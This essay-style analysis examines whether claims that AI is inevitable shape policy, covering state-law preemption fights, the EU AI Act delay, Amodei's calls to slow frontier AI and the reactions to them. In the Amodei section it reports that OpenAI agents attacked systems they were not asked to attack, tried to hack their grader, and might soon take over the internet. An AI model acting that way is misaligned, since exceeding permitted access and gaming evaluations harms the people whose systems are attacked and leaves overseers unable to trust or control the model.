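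Oldenburg and Papyshev's evidence only partly supports their argument. MIRI calls for an international "off switch" and a halt or strict controls, which would make no sense if nobody could stop AI. It treats disaster as nearly certain only if someone builds AI that is smarter than people and has the wrong goals. DAIR, by Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, imagines that communities can reshape AI or refuse it. Andreessen's manifesto fits their argument best, but even he writes as though regulators could hold technology back. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one text from each camp and did not trace whether any of them influenced a law, so they cannot show what effect the texts had on policy.

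They also describe a larger study by Bakiner (2023) of 302 responses to the draft AI Act. The respondents disagreed about how far law can or should guide technology, so a legislature that asks for comments evidently hears from people who think law can change AI's path as well as people who don't.

### What local officials wanted after ChatGPT

Two surveys, one before OpenAI released ChatGPT and one after, show how local US officials' views on AI changed. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023.

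| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

As AI became harder to avoid, these officials grew less optimistic about it and more interested in rules, whereas rationalizing it should have had the opposite effect. They mostly favored protective policies. Eighty percent supported stricter data privacy rules, 76 percent supported retraining for workers and 72 percent wanted regulation to ensure that AI in use was safe, robust and fair. The survey did not measure whether they thought AI was inevitable, and a year of alarming news could explain the change as well as ChatGPT itself could.

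Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about most of AI's benefits and risks, but Democrats wanted more regulation. Again, people with similar expectations disagreed about what to do. Most of the officials (57 percent) thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI within the next few years, so supporting regulation committed them to little.

Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, while state legislators introduced 191 in 2023 and enacted 14. Lawmakers proposed rules despite claims that AI could not be stopped, but they found it much harder to agree on them.

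### The attempt to bar state AI laws

Congress had passed no general AI law, so companies faced a growing number of state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argued that fifty sets of rules would burden American companies and help China. The Senate's version tied the ban to broadband funding, which put pressure on states to accept it.

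Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, opposed the ban. Other opponents worried that it would block state laws protecting children and musicians. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the provision, said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, and she saw that uncertainty as a reason to leave states free to act.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. But the ban's supporters could not find a majority, even though their party controlled Congress.

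The White House kept trying to limit state AI laws. Later that month, the federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, titled *Winning the Race*, recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. After Congress left a ban out of the annual defense bill, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and agencies to consider withholding some funds. The order gave much the same reasons as Cruz had: a patchwork of state rules and a race with America's adversaries.

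The White House's fact sheet on Trump's executive order is titled, in part, "Ensures a National Policy Framework" for AI, according to the American Presidency Project, a university archive. The order cannot ensure a national framework alone because an executive order cannot repeal state laws. Little more than a week after Trump signed it, New York's governor signed a law requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A similar law took effect in California in January 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI said it wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would continue to support state legislation, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026).

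Those who want to bar state AI laws often describe AI as unstoppable, yet their argument that California's law would help China assumes that regulation can slow American companies. If AI would advance at the same speed whatever the rules, the law could not help China. The assumption may be true, but it also means that Congress could slow those companies if it wanted to.

### Europe's delay

The European Union postponed parts of its AI Act for different reasons. The Act's requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay. A spokesman for the European Commission replied that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed a delay that November.

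The Commission's main argument was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants must make it accurate and robust, but without a standard it may not know which tests would satisfy a regulator. Some countries had also been slow to choose the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the Commission wanted to reduce the cost of compliance. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to move the rules to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as toys.

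| Decision | Main stated reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 | Burden of many state rules; China | The Senate removed it |
| US executive order, December 2025 | Burden of many state rules; race with adversaries | Federal pressure on states, but no power to repeal their laws |
| EU delay, proposed November 2025 | Late standards; cost | Most high-risk rules apply 16 months later than planned |

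None of these officials argued mainly that AI would arrive whatever they did. The EU's explanation, that standards were missing, is the easiest to check because anyone can see whether a standard exists. American regulators had a similar problem in 2016, when there was no objective test for an automated driver. But the EU's delay also gave companies much of what they had asked for, so lobbying may have mattered as much as the missing standards. Job applicants and borrowers will wait another 16 months for protection from systems already in use.

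The EU did not postpone the rules that took effect in August 2025 for companies that make general-purpose models, so developers of the most powerful models still have to assess and reduce serious risks.

### Amodei changes part of his claim

If inevitability claims influence policy, policy should respond when the people who make them change their minds. Dario Amodei of Anthropic provided a rough test in 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", and argued that even slowing AI substantially was untenable because others would build it. He also called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling", but did not apply that reasoning to the belief that nobody could slow AI. In his next policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's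 slow-moving talking tree.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the grader evaluating their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

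He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal. The other two depended on other companies and governments.

Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He wrote that even a year or two of delay could now greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn more from current models. This argument for delay applies even if the technology is certain to arrive.

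He still believed that powerful AI would arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". But he had changed his view of timing. In 2025 he had said that people could steer AI but not stop it, and now he added that they also had to slow down.

Whether a pause is feasible is a separate question from whether it is desirable. Feasibility depends on what companies and governments would do, and Amodei runs one of the companies, so he makes a pause less feasible when he says he doesn't want one. His main reason is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which is again the argument about rivals.

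### Support from competitors

Gupta (2026) reports in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development* that Altman agreed with the call and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds leading models, supported the call too. Murphy (2026) notes in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that an Anthropic employee had resigned days earlier, saying that the industry's leaders were "gambling with our lives".

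Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, since safety measures have significant costs. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News. Yet OpenAI's 2025 safety framework had allowed it to lower some safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued against a coordinated slowdown.

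The race models suggest that competitors need to slow down together, but a public statement does not let one company check what another is doing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and opposition from Trump as the remaining obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so that year.

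Antitrust law, which forbids many agreements among competitors, was another obstacle. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Part of the competitive pressure that people describe as unstoppable comes from laws that Congress can change.

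### Critics of the slowdown plan

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so a slowdown might protect its lead. Karpf wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulations change which uses of a technology make money.

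Amodei's wording gives this suspicion some support, since he promised that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the leading companies would be unlikely to accept a plan that made them lose their position. A fair test of his motives is whether Anthropic accepts rules that an outsider writes and enforces. In his second essay, Amodei did ask for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI.

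Others thought Dario Amodei was asking for far too little. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called this so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless". He imagined six more generations of models once AI takes over its own development. Six waits would total 84 days, less than a quarter of the shorter of the periods Amodei had said would help. The real delay would be even smaller, because Anthropic could keep using its previous model for the research. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and a small first step.

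*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, calls the essay it responds to a step in the right direction. But Lifland expects that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

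The length of the American lead is central to this disagreement. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and cut their rate of progress by 20 percent, while Chinese companies keep going at full speed. The lead disappears after two and a half years, in which the Americans have made two years' worth of progress. They have therefore gained six months, the length of their original lead. Slowing more sharply would use up the lead sooner but gain no more time. If safety work needs another year or two, the United States cannot gain that time on its own without falling behind, unless Chinese companies depend on copying American models and so slow down as well.

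Amodei wants talks with China, and compares a limit on AI's speed to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. This is most plausible if both countries slow down and each can verify that the other has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains more generally that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

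### The White House response

ABC News reported in mid-September that Trump opposed calls for a slowdown and that his White House did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. On September 29 he promised not to "stifle" AI, and the same day he had the heads of the leading companies sign a one-page safety agreement.

The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, relies on voluntary precautions. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies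 were accepting responsibility for safety.

Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown, but his company could sign the accord because its terms let everyone keep developing AI. The accord resembles in this respect the voluntary American guidance for self-driving cars from 2016 and 2017.

Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. Until then, most people had used "Super Intelligence" to mean a future AI far more capable than humans. Like the word "agribusiness", the new term could influence policy, in this case by making it seem that such AI already exists. Basu gives no evidence that it has affected a decision.

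### Public opinion on the pace of AI

In a review of earlier surveys, Hatz and colleagues report that Americans' concern about AI consistently outweighed their excitement, although many people felt both equally. Worry about AI's risks also appears to have grown in the few polls that repeated their questions. But people who worry about AI don't necessarily want it to slow down.

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if it meant slower development. Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible.

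A legislator who votes for binding safety rules is therefore unlikely to offend most voters. But the earlier experiment with AI petitions showed that people can hold an opinion without acting on it, and companies care much more than most voters about the details of AI bills. Public opinion may have helped to defeat the ban on state laws, which would have taken away protections that voters already had. To pass a new national law, though, legislators must agree on what it should contain.

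### What has changed so far

By early December 2026, calls for a slowdown had changed some companies' practices but not produced a federal law that limits the pace of AI.

| Change since September 2026 | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic |
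| OpenAI has promised to admit outside evaluators and postponed its share sale | OpenAI |
| Six companies have signed the White House accord | Any of the six |
| The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents | Either government |

The evaluators may be the most useful change. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that companies cooperate more easily when they can't hide their progress, and an evaluator with an office and a company laptop can see more than a regulator who reads a published report. But a company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave, whereas banking supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have legal authority.

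Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also put off some training. A delay is stronger evidence of caution than an essay, because a company in a race gives something up when it waits. How much it gives up depends on how long it waits and whether its competitors wait too.

These changes are hard to credit to Amodei's new position alone. OpenAI had published its own call for national rules and possible slowdowns days before his first essay, and Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures. The attack by OpenAI's agents probably influenced Amodei, Altman and the White House, just as a serious crash can influence both a company and its regulator. Twelve weeks is also very little time for Congress to write a law. A better test will come when a bill based on the five principles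 reaches a vote and its opponents have to say whether they think AI can't be slowed or shouldn't be.
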